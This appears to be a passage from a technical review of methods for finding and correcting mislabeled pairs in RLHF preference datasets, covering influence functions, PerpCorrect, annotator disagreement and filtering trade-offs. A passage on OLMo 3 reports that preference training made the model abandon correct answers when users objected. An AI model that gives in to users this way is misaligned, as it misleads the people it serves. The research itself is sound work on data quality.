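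| Detection method | Length bias | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the validation pairs | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to the nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The two distance methods flag outliers in the model's internal representation, but a mislabeled pair is not necessarily an outlier. The confidence score is equivalent to the margin, but it comes from a model that had already trained on each label four times, so held-out margins would be a fairer baseline.

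GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged which response in each pair was more helpful, with three examples in the prompt. At the same false alarm rate, influence found more of the flipped labels than either model did. The difference was 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for sycophancy against GPT-4o, and 25.6 and 11.9 points against Gemini. Both models date from 2024, and current ones might close the gap.

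The influence detector has low precision. To catch 80% of the labels flipped for length, it also has to flag 34% of the other pairs. It then flags about 790 flipped pairs and 4,700 others, a precision of 14%. For sycophancy, precision at the same recall is about 6%, barely above the 4% that random selection would give. Some of the other pairs were surely mislabeled to begin with, so these figures understate precision, but it is still too low to justify flipping labels automatically at such a threshold.

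Min and colleagues flipped the highest-scoring labels and retrained. Flipping 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy on the Concise set from 49.9% to 64.1% but lowered it on the Verbose set, where the chosen response is longer, from 44.9% to 38.1%. Overall accuracy, weighted by the size of the two sets, rose from 47% to 49%. The model trained on the original labels also reached only 49%, no better than guessing, so the gain on concise responses is poor evidence of a better reward model. The sycophancy results are more encouraging, though they come from only 321 pairs. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for the original labels. In both experiments, the pairs used to compute influence also served as test pairs, which inflates the results.

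In a simulation, the same scores were used to correct a labeler rather than individual labels. "Alice", the expert, labeled 432 pairs, and "Bob" labeled 8,218 using the wrong weights for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A classifier learned which combinations of these qualities separated Bob's harmful labels from his helpful ones, and Bob's weights were then replaced with the classifier's. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 points from 73%. Real annotators cannot adopt new weights so exactly.

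### The human review of 100 flagged pairs

The most direct evidence comes from the original, unaltered HH-RLHF labels. Min and colleagues trained on these labels, took the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence on each validation set, and drew 100 random pairs for comparison. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, picked the more helpful and honest response in each pair or called it a tie. They saw the responses in shuffled order and did not know the original labels.

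| Pairs reviewed | Mislabeled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged with the Concise set | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random, same training data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flagged with the Less Sycophantic set | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random, same training data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Selecting pairs by influence score raised the share of mislabeled pairs 3.6-fold for length and 1.7-fold for sycophancy, so the flagged pairs are well worth reviewing. But flipping all 100 pairs flagged for length without review would correct 47 labels and make 38 correct ones wrong.

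These are also the most suspect pairs in the dataset, so precision should be lower further down the ranking. If 13% of the 15,000 labels are wrong, there are about 1,950 errors, and the review covered only 47 of them. For comparison, GPT-4 disagreed with about 84% of the labels in Wang and colleagues' lowest-margin group, which made up 3% of their validation pairs. The two figures come from different reviewers, and only Min and colleagues' reviewers could call a tie. Still, the figures give no reason to think that influence is better than held-out margins at finding errors in general.

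### A test without a target bias

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tried influence scores without targeting any particular bias. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from OpenAI's summary comparisons. To save computation, they left out the original posts, so the reward model could judge a summary's style but not its accuracy. Their validation set was 100 random pairs with ordinary crowd labels. They estimated H⁻¹v with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure that is slower than DataInf but makes fewer simplifying assumptions.

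Removing the most harmful 10% of pairs and retraining raised test accuracy by 1.5%, the best result at any pruning level. The gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about three points either way.

Gradient similarity did no better than random selection at finding harmful pairs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that harmful pairs lie where the loss curves sharply, so ignoring the Hessian matters more for them. However, gradient similarity and influence largely agreed on which pairs were worst, so a real difference in the retraining results would be surprising. Gradient similarity did better at finding helpful pairs. Removing the top 30% by gradient similarity cut accuracy to chance, compared with about 56% when pairs were selected by influence.

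Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, had more success with gradient similarity, using 3,000 validation pairs from UltraFeedback. When they continued DPO training on the third of the data that most opposed the validation gradient, the average margin on test pairs fell below zero. The larger validation set may explain the difference. The average gradient of a hundred random pairs is noisy because the pairs reflect many unrelated preferences and include some wrong labels. It has a much clearer direction when all hundred pairs oppose the same bias.

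Accuracy may also be the wrong measure of success. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that randomly swapping 16% of HH-RLHF labels halved one reward model's average margin, and swapping 33% halved a larger model's, but accuracy did not fall in proportion. A cleaning method could therefore repair some of the damage without improving accuracy much.

### PerpCorrect

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, use trusted pairs to train a language model that checks the rest. Their method, PerpCorrect, relies on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text. The logarithm of perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token. For each pair, they compute

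D = log PPL(prompt + chosen) − log PPL(prompt + rejected).

If the average is 2.0 for the chosen text and 1.5 for the rejected one, D is 0.5, which means the chosen response is less likely under the model. Before any preference training, D is spread around zero for both correct and flipped labels. DPO training on about 50 trusted pairs shifts the model toward the preferred kind of response, so D then tends to be negative for correct labels and positive for flipped ones.

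Kong and colleagues fit two bell curves to the values of D, with means at −a and +a and the same standard deviation s. The fit also estimates ε, the share of flipped labels. They set the threshold where the two weighted curves cross, which works out to

threshold = (s² / 2a) × log((1 − ε)/ε).

The method flips the labels of pairs above the threshold. The paper's pseudocode has this comparison backwards. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and a and s are both 1. The threshold is then 0.69, and flipping every label above it would leave 11% of the labels wrong. If more training moved the curves apart until a = 2, 1.7% would remain wrong.

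To separate the curves, PerpCorrect repeats the process for several rounds. In later rounds, the model also trains on the pairs with the lowest D, keeping their labels, and the pairs with the highest D, flipping their labels. The number of added pairs grows by 2% of the dataset each round. Kong and colleagues keep the corrected dataset from the round in which the curves overlap least. The procedure resembles self-filtering and carries the same risk of confirmation bias.

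They tested the method on Golden HH, a variant of HH-RLHF with 12,066 training pairs, after flipping labels at random. In the table, "corrected loss" is Chowdhury and colleagues' adjustment for a known flip rate. The figures are the paper's "reward accuracy", which for reward models is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scores higher.

| Training method | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
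|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, uncorrected | 96.64 | 92.71 | 90.21 | 86.29 |
| Reward model, corrected loss | 95.92 | 93.73 | 92.05 | 90.62 |
| Reward model, PerpCorrect | 96.38 | 94.04 | 93.99 | 93.17 |
| DPO, uncorrected | 92.53 | 82.62 | 68.50 | 53.15 |
| DPO, corrected loss | 96.65 | 95.22 | 93.90 | 90.45 |
| DPO, PerpCorrect | 97.51 | 96.24 | 95.53 | 94.92 |

The benefit for reward models is much smaller than for DPO. PerpCorrect adds nothing when 10% of labels are flipped, 1.3 points at 20% and 6.9 at 40%. The first three columns are the most relevant, because Min and colleagues' reviewers found 13% of randomly sampled pairs mislabeled in one part of HH-RLHF and 33% in another.

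Golden HH is also unusually easy. Reward models score about 96% on it, compared with about 70% on HH-RLHF in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so a flipped label is easy to spot. On OASST1, a harder dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated, DPO with the small phi-2 model scored 66.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 52.4% with 40% flipped. With PerpCorrect, it scored 71.3% and 68.5%.

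All of these tests used random flips, so they leave out the systematic errors for which trusted labels should be most useful. Real datasets also contain many near ties, whose values of D would cluster around zero and make the two curves harder to tell apart.

### What the trusted labels cost

Both methods need few trusted pairs. With 40% of Golden HH labels flipped, DPO with PerpCorrect scored 81.4% using 10 trusted pairs, 88.3% using 20, 95.4% using 50 and 96.0% using 200. Min and colleagues' detector stopped improving at about 50 validation pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. If three people spend ten minutes each on a pair, checking 100 pairs takes 50 hours of work.

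Computation can take more resources than collecting the labels. PerpCorrect doubled the total running time from about 12 hours to 24. Zhang, Wang and colleagues needed ten hours to compute influence for only 5,000 training pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model, even without the Hessian. Their faster substitute took five minutes. It combines a pair's margin with the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy tuned on the validation set. Its selections overlapped with those of the influence scores by 70 to 78%. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activations, perform about as well as influence functions and run more than ten times faster.

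These small numbers apply to one bias or to random flips. A trusted set that represents a whole dataset has to be larger. If 1% of the prompts ask for mathematical proofs, a random sample of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of containing none, and getting 50 proofs would take about 5,000 pairs. Targeted sampling needs fewer pairs, but the developer has to suspect a problem with proofs first. The Skywork-Reward-V2 team, which wanted a general standard, verified roughly 100,000 pairs.

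Some of the labeling budget should go to checking the result. A random trusted set, such as the 5% sample suggested for Collaborative Reward Modeling, can estimate the error rate. Reviewing 100 flagged pairs shows whether flipping them would do more good than harm. The pairs used for these checks should not be used to decide which pairs to flag.

### When the trusted set is biased or too narrow

Influence functions score training labels by the preferences in the validation set, whether or not those preferences are good. When Min and colleagues replaced the Concise set with the Verbose set, the AUC for detecting length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202, and the detector ranked the flipped labels among the most helpful in the dataset. The labels in the Verbose set were no worse than those in the Concise set, but the annotators had preferred the longer response in each pair.

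The two AUCs are almost symmetric around 0.5, which suggests that the score depends heavily on whether a label favors the longer response. The score also measures something besides length, since a rule that flagged every pair with a longer chosen response would have an AUC of only about 0.64 in this dataset. But a developer who cleans with the Concise set alone will also remove sound labels that favor longer answers, which is consistent with the lower accuracy on the Verbose set after retraining. A trusted set should include pairs in which the longer response is better.

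Trusted pairs from another source are less useful. Using 145 HelpSteer2 pairs in which the more helpful response was also shorter gave an AUC of 0.620. HelpSteer2 has more varied prompts and responses from a newer model, so its gradients are less informative about HH-RLHF pairs.

Even a suitable validation set is a sample, and training data can fit it too closely. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on the third of the pairs most aligned with the validation gradient first lowered the test loss and then raised it, while training on the middle third lowered it steadily. They recommend discarding both the most and the least aligned pairs. A very favorable influence score therefore does not guarantee a good pair.

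Some problems do not come from a small set of bad pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) examines the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train the open model OLMo 3. DPO on these pairs more than doubled how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The researchers ranked the pairs with the method in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which compares the difference between a pair's two responses with the change in the model's behavior, both measured in the model's internal activations. Removing the 60,000 top-ranked pairs did not reduce the sycophancy, although in earlier work removing 30,000 had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior.

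This is apparently because one large, fairly sycophantic model wrote the chosen responses in much of the dataset, and a small, less sycophantic one wrote the rejected responses. Even if each label is right, the dataset as a whole can teach the model to give in to users. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports similar failures for ordinary fine-tuning data, where no attribution method beat random filtering on most behaviors.

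A trusted set also covers only the behaviors that someone thought to include. Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, describes an analysis which found that preference training had unexpectedly made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The analysis looked for changes in behavior without defining them in advance, whereas an influence score needs validation pairs that already cover the behavior of concern.

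## Telling label errors from genuine disagreement

A detection method flags a pair as suspect without giving a reason. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and the method flags 80% of the 100 that are mislabeled, 40% of the 250 that are contested, and 4% of the 650 that have a clear winner and the right label.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Flagged | Share of all flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled | 100 | 80 | 39% |
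| Contested | 250 | 100 | 49% |
| Clear and correctly labeled | 650 | 26 | 13% |

Of the 206 flagged pairs, fewer than 40% are errors and nearly half are contested. Without the contested pairs, precision would be 75%. Experiments that plant random flips in clean data give a precision close to 75%, because all the disagreement they add comes from errors.

The 40% is the most uncertain number in the example. If the detector flagged only 20% of the contested pairs, precision would rise to 51%. Human review also does not settle which flagged labels are errors. Min and colleagues' reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong, meaning that they preferred the other response, but reviewers can also prefer the other response when a pair is contested.

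### Six noise estimates for HH-RLHF

The share of a dataset's labels judged to be noisy depends heavily on who or what checks them. Estimates for HH-RLHF range from 13% to 39%.

| Check | Share of HH-RLHF labels disputed |
|---|---|
| Min and colleagues' reviewers, first random sample | 13% |
| Min and colleagues' reviewers, second random sample | 33% |
| Mean margin of ten reward models | 25% |
| One reward model, on pairs it had not trained on | about 30% |
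| Anthropic's researchers, compared with crowd workers | about 37% |
| Cleanlab | 39% |

The Cleanlab figure comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, which introduced SelectiveRM. The paper also gives estimates of 48% for SHP (a dataset of Reddit comments), 6% for UltraFeedback, 4% for HelpSteer and 1% for PKU-SafeRLHF.

The two high figures probably describe single responses rather than preference pairs. The paper lists 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the dataset's training split, and SelectiveRM works on single responses. Cleanlab therefore seems to have classified each response separately, presumably with chosen responses labeled good and rejected ones labeled bad. The researchers do not explain in the appendix how they labeled the responses in HH-RLHF or SHP.

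Classifying single responses this way can make correct labels look wrong. Suppose the two responses to an easy prompt deserve scores of 3 and 2, and the two responses to a hard prompt deserve 1 and 0. If annotators label both pairs correctly, the 3 and the 1 become "good" and the 2 and the 0 become "bad", even though the 2 is better than the 1. A classifier that scores quality perfectly and uses a cutoff between 2 and 1 would contradict two of the four labels. The 39% is therefore not comparable with the 25% from margins.

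The low estimates also call for caution, because they only mean that a classifier can predict the ratings from the text, which it can do just as well when the ratings share a bias. The paper treats these estimates as evidence that the other three datasets can serve as ground truth. The rankings from FsfairX, the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used, differed from the labels on about 25% of UltraFeedback's pairs, four times Cleanlab's estimate for the same dataset.

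### What annotators disagree about

Datasets with several labels per pair show how often annotators disagree, and about what.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators. It avoids "disagreement" because the word implies that the views cannot all be right. Variation can come from an ambiguous item, an unsure annotator, a real difference of opinion or a question with several correct answers.

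*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreement among annotators in two preference datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four annotators, who could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

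HelpSteer2's developers removed the samples with the most disagreement before releasing the dataset publicly, so estimates of label noise from the public release apply only to the filtered data.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
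| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or made-up facts in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors. The last row is the closest to mislabeling, but it records errors in the responses rather than in the labels. Such a pair is mislabeled if the annotator missed a false statement and would change the label after seeing it, and contested if the annotator saw the false statement and still preferred the response.

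The table probably understates how often carelessness causes splits. Almost any two responses differ in length or formatting, so a researcher looking for the cause of a split can blame one of those differences even if an annotator misclicked. Coding a sample of pairs on which everyone agreed would have shown how often the same differences occur without a split.

Random errors alone could also produce many split votes. If every MultiPref pair had a clear winner and each of the four annotators independently picked the wrong response 11.6% of the time, about 39% of pairs would still have at least one dissenting vote. This calculation ignores ties and slight preferences. The type of split is better evidence of genuine disagreement than the total number of splits. Under the same assumptions, only 6% of pairs would split two against two, whereas a pair would split that way 37.5% of the time if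 each annotator were equally likely to choose either response.

### Reward models and judges on split pairs

Zhang and colleagues found that a developer cannot use near-zero margins to tell evenly divided pairs from label errors, even though the Bradley–Terry model implies that evenly divided pairs should have margins near zero.

A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 to predict the combined 1-to-5 ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and 0.86 apart when most annotators called a tie. When annotators significantly preferred different responses, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the first case than the second.

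Using a small gap to pick out the significantly diverging pairs worked slightly worse than guessing, with an area under the curve between 0.40 and 0.49 across six single-score reward models. Training on every annotator's label instead of the combined one did not help.

A likely reason is that reward models learn broad patterns. If annotators across the dataset tend to favor detailed answers, the model scores the detailed answer clearly higher even on a prompt where half of them would want a short one. The label from an annotator who chose the short answer then has a strongly negative margin, and a detector cannot distinguish it from a mistake.

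Reward models that output a distribution do somewhat better. One version predicts a mean and a variance for each response and is trained on all the annotators' labels. It reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 and treats a response as divisive if 1 and 5 are both likely. It reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Both are still weak detectors, and they need several labels per pair for training.

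LLM judges have the same problem. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed on a preference and 73.8% of pairs where they disagreed. When annotators were split between a response that complied with a sensitive request and one that refused, the judge favored the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who used this judge to clean the data would flag most of the labels from annotators who preferred the refusal in these pairs.

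### What one score does with different annotators

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator was following.

A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited comparisons provably ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response, across all other possible responses and all hidden contexts. It reflects how many people prefer a response, but not how much it matters to them.

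Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 units from hearing about the grant, while the other 80% lose 1 unit. Mentioning it benefits users by 1.2 units on average, but four in five labels go against it, so its margin is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. The reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave the grant out. A detector trained on these labels would flag the 20% that favor mentioning it, which are the only evidence that anyone needs the information.

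Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that treating disagreement as noise is harmless if people's deviations from the average follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. The reward model then still ranks responses by average benefit. The grant example does not meet this condition because opinions vary far more about one answer than about the other. In general, no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

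The labeling criterion is a large source of hidden context in HH-RLHF. Annotators chose the more helpful response in about half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the rest. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness half matched 49.5% of the helpfulness labels, no better than chance. If a developer used that model to detect label errors, it would flag about half of the helpfulness labels even if every one were correct.

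Training on both halves of HH-RLHF reduces the conflict between their labels but doesn't remove it. A model trained on both agreed with 68.2% of the helpfulness labels, compared with 72.6% for one trained on the helpfulness half alone. Some pairs with negative margins in HH-RLHF therefore probably have correct labels that follow the other instruction. With little extra work, a developer can avoid mistaking these labels for errors by computing margins separately for each half.

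A distributional reward model can reveal a difference even when its source is not recorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in learned scores came from differences between responses rather than from spread within a single response's distribution. For their mean-and-variance model, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness half of the data, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined share suggests that the dataset as a whole contains conflicting labels, but it does not identify which ones.

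### What filtering does to a 70/30 split

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A, 30% prefer B, and all of them mean it. A detector trained on their labels learns that A usually wins, so it flags 80% of the labels for B and 5% of the labels for A. After the developer discards the flagged labels, 66.5 of the original 70 per hundred remain for A and 6 of the original 30 remain for B, which raises A's share from 70% to 92%.

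The margin that fits the data best is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. It rises from log(70/30), or 0.85, to log(66.5/6), or 2.4. In general,

new margin = old margin + log(share of majority labels kept / share of minority labels kept).

Here the filter adds log(0.95/0.20), or 1.56, whatever the original split was.

| Real split | Split after filtering | Margin before | Margin after |
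|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 85/15 | 0.20 | 1.76 |
| 70/30 | 92/8 | 0.85 | 2.41 |
| 90/10 | 98/2 | 2.20 | 3.76 |

Close splits change the most, and an almost evenly divided group ends up looking nearly as united as one that began at 90/10. Because the ranking of A and B stays the same, an accuracy test would not detect the change.

Filtering out the minority labels improves the data if those labels are mistakes. If everyone prefers A but 30% of the labels were flipped at random, the labels also split 70/30. The margin should then be large, so raising it from 0.85 to 2.4 makes it more accurate. With one anonymous label per pair, genuine disagreement and random label errors produce identical data, so analyzing the labels alone cannot determine whether the filter is correcting the reward model or making it overconfident.

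Majority voting is the extreme case because it removes every minority label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models trained on majority votes with models trained on the actual vote proportions. The majority-vote models had larger margins, as the formula predicts.

The effect of majority voting depended on the test. With MultiPref as training data, it raised accuracy from 71.7% to 75.9% on RewardBench, where most pairs have a clear winner. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.1%. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose from 0.236 to 0.295. The majority-vote model was so overconfident that it scored worse than a model that always predicts 50%, which would score 0.25. The RewardBench gain may not be general, since majority voting lowered accuracy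 there when Fang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3.

### Reasons to filter anyway

A developer may want labels to follow a single standard rather than reflect the range of annotators' preferences. If the policy is that a chatbot never gives out home addresses, a label from an annotator who sincerely prefers a response containing one still contradicts that standard. The label is therefore an error under the definition used for mislabeled pairs, and removing it is correct.

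This argument supports filtering by the developer's standard, which may differ from the majority's. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy of refusing whenever any user thinks the model should. Under that policy, one vote for refusal outweighs three for compliance. A detector trained on the labels would remove the minority refusal votes that the policy depends on.

A second reason is that people may be less consistent when two answers are nearly tied. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal information. Ten of them repeated some of their judgments three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called one answer much better, but in only 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. The researchers kept only the strong preferences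 for training and testing their reward model. The samples are small, and a gap this size could be chance. But if it is real, a label on a slight preference carries little information, so removing it does little harm.

A filter can remove near ties with little loss, but annotators can have strong preferences on both sides of a contested pair, so the filter should treat the two differently. Margins alone will not distinguish them. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer their choice would help, and it adds only one click to each judgment.

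Some researchers separate label errors from genuine disagreement by definition. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) supplements each preference label with a rating of each response as good, normal or bad. If the chosen response has a lower rating than the rejected one, the method treats the pair as an annotation error and removes it. If two annotators choose the same response but one rates the rejected response normal and the other rates it bad, the method treats the difference as legitimate disagreement and models it. The first rule catches contradictions within a record. But the second applies only when annotators prefer the same response, so it doesn't cover a case where one patient wants candor and another wants gentleness.

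The main argument against filtering is that it harms particular groups of people. Sincere minority labels come repeatedly from the same annotators, whereas random errors are spread over all of them. Removing both at the same rate improves the average label but can remove a group's preferences from the data entirely.

### Asking the same annotator twice

The most direct test for a mislabeled pair is to ask the annotator to label it again. If the annotator picks the other response, the first label was a mistake or the two responses were nearly tied. If the annotator stands by a label that others reject, the disagreement is more likely to be genuine.

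Repeat labels also give an estimate of the error rate. Suppose each judgment goes against the person's settled preference with probability e. The two judgments match if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

Overall agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was 68%, which corresponds to e = 0.2. Agreement on strong and slight preferences corresponds to e of about 0.15 and 0.29, respectively. These values of e are probably too high, because people can change their minds in three days.

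The formula also applies to two different people who share a preference. If each errs 20% of the time, they will agree on only 68% of pairs. Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers agreed on 63%. If they also erred 20% of the time, the two groups truly preferred different responses in about 14% of pairs, not the 37% on which their labels differed. This is only an illustration, because the error rate and the 63% agreement come from different tasks. But we need to know how consistent each person's own labels are before we can interpret agreement between people.

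In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such inconsistency in existing data, using scores from 0 to 100 rather than preference pairs. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, they found 44 cases in which the same person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same chatbot reply to "Hello". Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model.

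Of the 44 cases, 25 were classified as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real opinion to report, and 14 as "constructed preferences", where the person formed a view on the spot and a different consideration came to mind each time. The distinction matters for cleaning because the first kind of label is useless, while the second has some information. But the scores alone would not separate the two, and the classification rests mainly on content. For example, a question about a celebrity gives people something to have an opinion about, while a greeting does not.

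In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so the filter made the dataset's ratings stricter.

It is unclear whether this improved the labels. Part of the link may be mechanical, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which is some evidence that the filter did not remove a recognizable group. They leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

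### Asking several annotators

Several labels on one pair show whether a dissenting view is rare or common, but this takes more labels than one might expect. Suppose annotators err 10% of the time on clear pairs and split 70/30 on contested ones, and clear pairs outnumber contested ones three to one. The table shows what one can infer from four votes on a pair.

| Vote | Chance on a clear pair | Chance on a contested pair | Probability that the pair is contested |
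|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 66% | 25% | 11% |
| 3–1 | 30% | 49% | 35% |
| 2–2 | 5% | 26% | 64% |

When each pair has four votes, a single dissenting vote is more likely to be an error than a sign of genuine disagreement. Even when the vote is tied, there is about a one in three chance that the pair has a clear winner. Four votes are enough to estimate how many contested pairs a dataset has, but not to classify each pair with confidence.

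Knowing who cast each vote makes the votes much more useful, because errors and differences in values produce different patterns across pairs. Suppose each annotator labels 20 pairs that set candor against gentleness, and 70% of all the labels favor candor. If everyone is unsure, most annotators will choose candor between 10 and 18 times. If the annotators fall into two groups with opposing values, some will choose it nearly every time and others almost never. This test works even if no two annotators label the same pair.

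*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) turns this idea into a statistical model. The model divides the variation in labels into parts due to item difficulty, each annotator's stable tendencies, and relationships between annotators, such as two people who regularly interpret items alike. In the paper's case study, much of the disagreement came from stable tendencies and consistent alignments between annotators, and difficulty did not dominate. We would expect this pattern from differences in outlook rather than accidental errors.

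Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items that these tests need. A developer collecting new data can include repeated items at little cost. For an existing dataset, they can collect extra labels for the flagged pairs alone. In the example at the start, three more opinions on each of the 206 flagged pairs would take 618 judgments, compared with 3,000 for the whole dataset.

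### Asking for reasons

Consistency checks cannot detect an annotator who misunderstands a criterion but applies it consistently. For example, an annotator may take "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "useful for the task", and label every pair accordingly. The labels will be stable over time and will look like a sincere minority view. Ghafouri and colleagues note that such a misunderstanding calls for better instructions, whereas a real difference in values may call for a reward model that represents both sides.

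An annotator's written reason can expose a misunderstanding. "I chose B because it has more facts" shows which standard the annotator used, and "I chose B because A gets the date wrong" is a claim someone can check.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) uses annotators' reasons to separate label errors from genuine disagreement. In the first round, annotators labeled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their labels. In the second, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label. In one item, four explanations supported "contradiction" and one supported "follows". After the second round, only "contradiction" remained, and the researchers marked the other label as an error. If several labels each keep an explanation that annotators accept, all of those labels count as legitimate.

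Annotators' judgments of their own labels fit the definition of a mislabeled pair most closely, because they show which labels people would withdraw. Rejection by others is more ambiguous, because someone who values candor may be unconvinced by a sincere argument for the gentler response. This is a greater risk with preferences than with logical relations between sentences.

Annotators' reasons also help explain disagreements that remain after review. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted explanations for the same kind of task into categories and found that annotators who reasoned in the same way usually chose the same label. If this holds for preference pairs, annotators who split because some cite length and others cite completeness probably differ in taste. If both sides cite accuracy, the pair is worth checking for a factual mistake.

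The procedure is slow. Each *VariErr NLI* annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second to cover 500 items, or roughly five minutes per item. At that pace, four people would need about 330 hours in total to review 1,000 flagged pairs, and probably more, since chatbot responses are usually much longer than the sentences in that study. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to write and validate the explanations instead. That saves annotators time, but for preference pairs it would bring back the judge's standard, including any tendency to rate arguments for compliance above arguments for refusal.

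## Flipping, discarding or relabeling suspect pairs

Suppose a flagged pair is mislabeled with probability q, and count a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. Keeping the pair then contributes an expected signal of (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. Flipping it contributes 2q − 1, and discarding it contributes 0. Keeping is best when q is below one half, and flipping is best when q is above it. By this measure, a developer who knows q has no reason to discard the pair.

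Flipping every flagged pair reduces errors only if wrong labels outnumber right ones. Without ties, that means q must exceed one half. If 47 of 100 flagged pairs are mislabeled (q = 0.47) and none are ties, flipping them all leaves 53 errors. Min and colleagues' 100 pairs flagged for length also had 47 wrong labels, but 15 pairs were ties and only 38 labels were right, so flipping them all would reduce the errors from 47 to 38.

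### Why discarding can still win

Discarding a suspect pair can work better than keeping or flipping it, even when the developer knows the probability q that its label is wrong, because ordinary training gives a nearly random label as much weight as a reliable one. Suppose a reward model decides which of two kinds of response is better by the majority of three similar pairs, each labeled correctly 90% of the time. It is right 97.2% of the time. If two flagged pairs with q = 0.47 are added, the majority of five is right 92.6% of the time when the developer keeps their labels and 91.0% when the developer flips them. Keeping the two labels would do no harm if their weight were small enough to match their reliability.

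If every pair adds the same amount of noise, the signal-to-noise ratio of N pairs with total signal S is proportional to S/√N. Adding a pair raises that ratio only if the pair's signal exceeds S/2N, half the average. If 15% of the other labels are wrong, the average signal is 0.7, so a new pair needs a signal above 0.35. As a rough rule, the developer should then keep pairs with q below about one third, flip those with q above about two thirds, and discard the rest.

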